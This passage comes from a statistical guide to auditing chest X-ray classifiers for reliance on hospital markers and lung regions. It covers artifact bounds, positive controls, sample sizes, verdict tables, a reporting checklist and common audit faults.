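Now suppose that one of the copies had given a corrected change of 0.03. With a = 0.03, the upper limit is 0.053 and the claim is not shown. If the estimate and the spread between films stayed the same, the number of films needed would be

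n = [1.645 × 0.16 / (0.05 − 0.03 − 0.010)]² = 693,

where 0.16 is the standard deviation of the differences. But a new sample won't reproduce the estimate exactly. If the true corrected change is 0.010, a test with 693 films passes only about half the time, and an 80 percent chance takes about 1,580. If the plan allows for two tests at 2.5 percent each, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 1.96 and the 693 films become 984.

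If a copy had given 0.045, the estimate plus the artifact bound would be 0.055, so no number of films would be enough unless the estimate fell. A developer who bears the burden would then fail. An auditor who bears it would also have no finding, because reliance could be anywhere from −0.048 to 0.068 and the auditor would have to show that it is at least 0.05.

The auditor can also report the value of a at which the verdict changes. With 400 films, the marker claim passes if a is below 0.027. If a is between 0.027 and 0.04, the claim could pass with more films, but above 0.04 it would need a better test. A reader who disagrees with the auditor's bound can use these two figures to check whether the disagreement matters.

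### The positive control

The pass counts only if the same test can detect reliance about as large as the margin. To check this, the developer supplies a copy of the model trained to use the marker. Suppose the copy's reliance, measured on true comparison films, is 0.05.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built models like this copy to test explanation methods in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays from one age group and trained networks to predict the age group. They then added the tag to other X-rays and measured how often the prediction switched to the tagged group. They classified a network as relying on the tag if the prediction switched more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10 percent of the time for every tag or pattern they tried. The check is sensible,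 but a network that relies on the tag so heavily would be too easy a control here.

The developer can adjust how heavily the copy relies on the marker by changing how often the marker appears with pneumonia in the training films. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, planted a hospital tag in 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 percent of the training films that showed an enlarged heart, and in none that didn't. On test films with the same pattern of tags, the classifiers' AUC rose with the percentage, which suggests that they relied more heavily on the tag. A developer could train copies at several low percentages and keep the one whose reliance is closest to the margin.

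The auditor then paints over the marker in the copy's films and subtracts the controls, as for the product. The plan requires a corrected change that is clearly above zero and within 0.015 of the copy's known reliance. Suppose the corrected change is 0.046, with a standard error of 0.008. The control works, and the marker claim passes.

If the corrected change had been 0.012, the test would have missed 0.038 of the copy's reliance. The artifact bound would then need to rise from 0.015 to 0.038, which would put the product's upper limit at 0.061. The pass would therefore be void and the claim unsettled.

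### The lung claim

The auditor covers both lungs with grey and subtracts the effect of covering other parts of the film. The net fall is 0.18, with a standard error of 0.015. That is 12 standard errors from zero, but the claim requires reliance of at least 0.10.

The artifact is harder to limit here. The lungs take up much of the film, and there is no irrelevant region of the same size and shape to use as a control. The auditor uses several smaller regions together and settles on a = 0.06. The lower limit for reliance is

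0.18 − 1.645 × 0.015 − 0.06 = 0.095,

so the claim is not shown.

*Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason for caution about such claims. Classifiers trained on full chest films from a Spanish hospital did better on films with the lungs blacked out than on films showing only the lungs, for all five conditions studied. A radiology resident identified only 2 of the 35 conditions present in films without the lungs, so the classifiers were probably using cues that a doctor wouldn't. But a film that shows only the lungs is mostly black, so some of the poor performance on those films may be an artifact. Performance improved when the films showed a box around the lungs instead of their exact outline, which could mean that nearby tissue was useful or that the films looked more like the training films.

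The developer can test more films or find a better replacement for the lungs. The table assumes that the net fall stays at 0.18 and the spread between films doesn't change.

| Remedy | Artifact bound a | Films | Lower limit | Lung claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 400 | 0.095 | Not shown |
| More films | 0.06 | 609 | Just above 0.100 | Shown |
| Unlimited films | 0.06 | No limit | 0.120 | Shown |
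| Better replacement | 0.03 | 400 | 0.125 | Shown |

Halving the artifact bound raises the lower limit more than adding any number of films would. It also leaves more room for disagreement about the bound. If the correct bound for the grey patches were 0.08, no number of films would establish the claim, but the test with the better replacement would still pass with a bound of 0.05.

Getting more films is easier if the hospital has thousands in storage. As with the marker, the minimum of 609 films gives only an even chance of passing, and an 80 percent chance takes about 1,390. With the better replacement, 400 films give a 95 percent chance if the true net fall is still 0.18. A second test with a smaller artifact could give a noticeably different net fall, though, because the first test is consistent with reliance anywhere from 0.12 to 0.24 before sampling error. The second test's net fall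 would have to be above 0.155 for the claim to pass.

A better replacement would turn the diseased areas into clear lung, as the comparison film x\* requires. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) describes a way to make and check such edits. The researchers erased each lesion with an inpainting program, which fills an area to match its surroundings, and repeated the erasures with two other programs. As a control, they filled only a ring around the intact lesion. They also pasted the original lesion back into the erased image. If the classifier's output changes when only the ring is filled, or stays changed after the lesion is restored, the editing is affecting the result. The auditor should also compare the rest of the film before and after editing, since the generator that Cooke and colleagues used sometimes enlarged the heart when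 that was not part of the requested edit.

If the hospital has the films, the auditor should run more of them first because that is quick. If anyone has a serious reason to think the bound of 0.06 is too small, the better replacement is worth the extra work. Either way, the second test counts as another attempt.

### Verdicts by artifact bound and burden of proof

The table uses the original 400 films for each claim and assumes that the positive control works.

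| Claim | a | Range for reliance | Finding | Developer bears the burden | Auditor bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the marker (below 0.05) | 0.015 | −0.018 to 0.038 | Shown | Accept | Accept |
| Ignores the marker (below 0.05) | 0.03 | −0.033 to 0.053 | Not settled | Refuse | Claim stands |
| Ignores the marker (below 0.05) | 0.045 | −0.048 to 0.068 | Not settled | Refuse | Claim stands |
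| Reads the lungs (at least 0.10) | 0.06 | 0.095 to 0.265 | Not settled | Refuse | Claim stands |
| Reads the lungs (at least 0.10) | 0.03 | 0.125 to 0.235 | Shown | Accept | Accept |

An audit report should state the finding and the decision separately, so that a reader with a different view of the burden of proof can use the same evidence.

### A model report

Drug researchers have a standard for reporting tests of this kind. EQUATOR Network's *Update to CONSORT checklist for reporting noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2013) announces a revised checklist with examples for the items that differ from those for ordinary trials. An audit report needs a similar checklist, plus entries for the artifact bound and the controls.

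| Item | Marker claim | Lung claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The version on sale, with fixed weights | The same |
| Films | 400 ordinary films from one named hospital, one per patient | 400 films of patients with pneumonia, same hospital, one per patient |
| Comparison film | Same film with a marker drawn at random from all the hospitals | Same patient with clear lungs and the same markers |
| Margin and reason | 0.05, because a larger shift would change the priority of too many films | 0.10, the least reliance that would justify the claim |
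| Burden and false-pass rate | Developer, 5% | Developer, 5% |
| Alteration and controls | Painted rectangle, with 39 matched patches | Grey over both lungs, with several smaller regions |
| Corrected change (standard error) | 0.010 (0.008) | 0.18 (0.015) |
| Artifact bound and basis | 0.015, from shuffled-marker copies | 0.06, a judgement based on imperfect controls |
| Positive control | Found 0.046 in a copy with reliance of 0.05 | Needed only to refute the claim |
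| Range for reliance | −0.018 to 0.038 | 0.095 to 0.265 |
| Finding | Shown | Not settled |
| Decision | Accept | Refuse for now |
| Finding changes if | a is 0.027 or more | a is below 0.055 |
| Attempts so far | One | One |
| Not covered | Other hospitals, and other cues to the hospital such as the scanner | Other hospitals, and which signs in the lungs the classifier uses |

The finding can take three values.

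- Shown: the whole range for reliance agrees with the claim, and any positive control the claim needs has worked.
- Refuted: the whole range contradicts the claim.
- Not settled: the range includes values on both sides of the margin, or a positive control the finding needs has failed.

Chapagai and colleagues provide a good example of how to report a small effect. They fixed their three hypotheses before the analysis and labelled later analyses as exploratory. They also gave upper bounds on the improvement instead of just reporting "not significant". They reported that adding the heat maps to a warning system tuned at the NIH could not have improved its AUC by more than 0.011 at any of the three sites. When they retuned the system with local labels, the data could exclude only improvements above 0.024 for findings the networks had flagged. They didn't set a margin in advance, so readers have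 to judge whether those amounts matter.

### Common faults and how to spot them

A reviewer can often find a fault in an audit without running the classifier.

| Fault | Sign in the report |
|---|---|
| Treating the raw fall as reliance | No control patches, or a z-score calculated before subtracting them |
| Treating "not significant" as "no reliance" | A p-value above 0.05 with no margin or interval |
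| Using controls unlike the marker | Control patches in dark, empty corners and a control fall near zero |
| Choosing the margin after the result | No dated plan, and a margin just above the upper limit |
| Assuming away the artifact | No artifact bound, or a bound with no reasons |
| Using a positive control that is too easy | A control effect many times the margin |
| Reporting only the successful test | One alteration or region, and no count of attempts |
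| Hiding opposite effects in an average | One figure for several hospitals, with a wide spread between films |
| Counting films as independent when they aren't | More films than patients, and no adjustment |
| Stretching the marker claim to the hospital | "Doesn't use the hospital" in the conclusion, but only the marker was altered |
| Reusing an old artifact bound | Control films from a different hospital or model version |
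| Leaving bad data in the sample | No record of anyone looking at the films |

The effect of some of these faults can be calculated. If the 400 marker films had come from 100 patients, with four films each and a correlation of 0.5 between a patient's differences, the true standard error would be about 0.013 instead of 0.008. The upper limit would rise from 0.038 to 0.046, close to the margin. Bad data can be surprisingly obvious. Pedersen and colleagues found an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases in one public collection of chest films. They also found visible chest drains in three of five films they inspected with the label "no drain".

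Even work that looks careful commonly treats "not significant" as "no effect." Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled three attention heads in a chest X-ray classifier. The diagnosis changed in 9.8 percent of the 123 films where the main head had focused on the corner and in 11.7 percent of the other 77. The difference was not significant (p = 0.532), and they concluded that the text-reading mechanism is "completely invisible" to tests of the model's output. But with so few films, the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9.4 to 5.5 percentage points, so the data can't exclude a noticeably larger effect on the films where the head focused on the corner. A more direct test would fill in the text and measure how much the diagnosis changes, with a margin and controls chosen beforehand.
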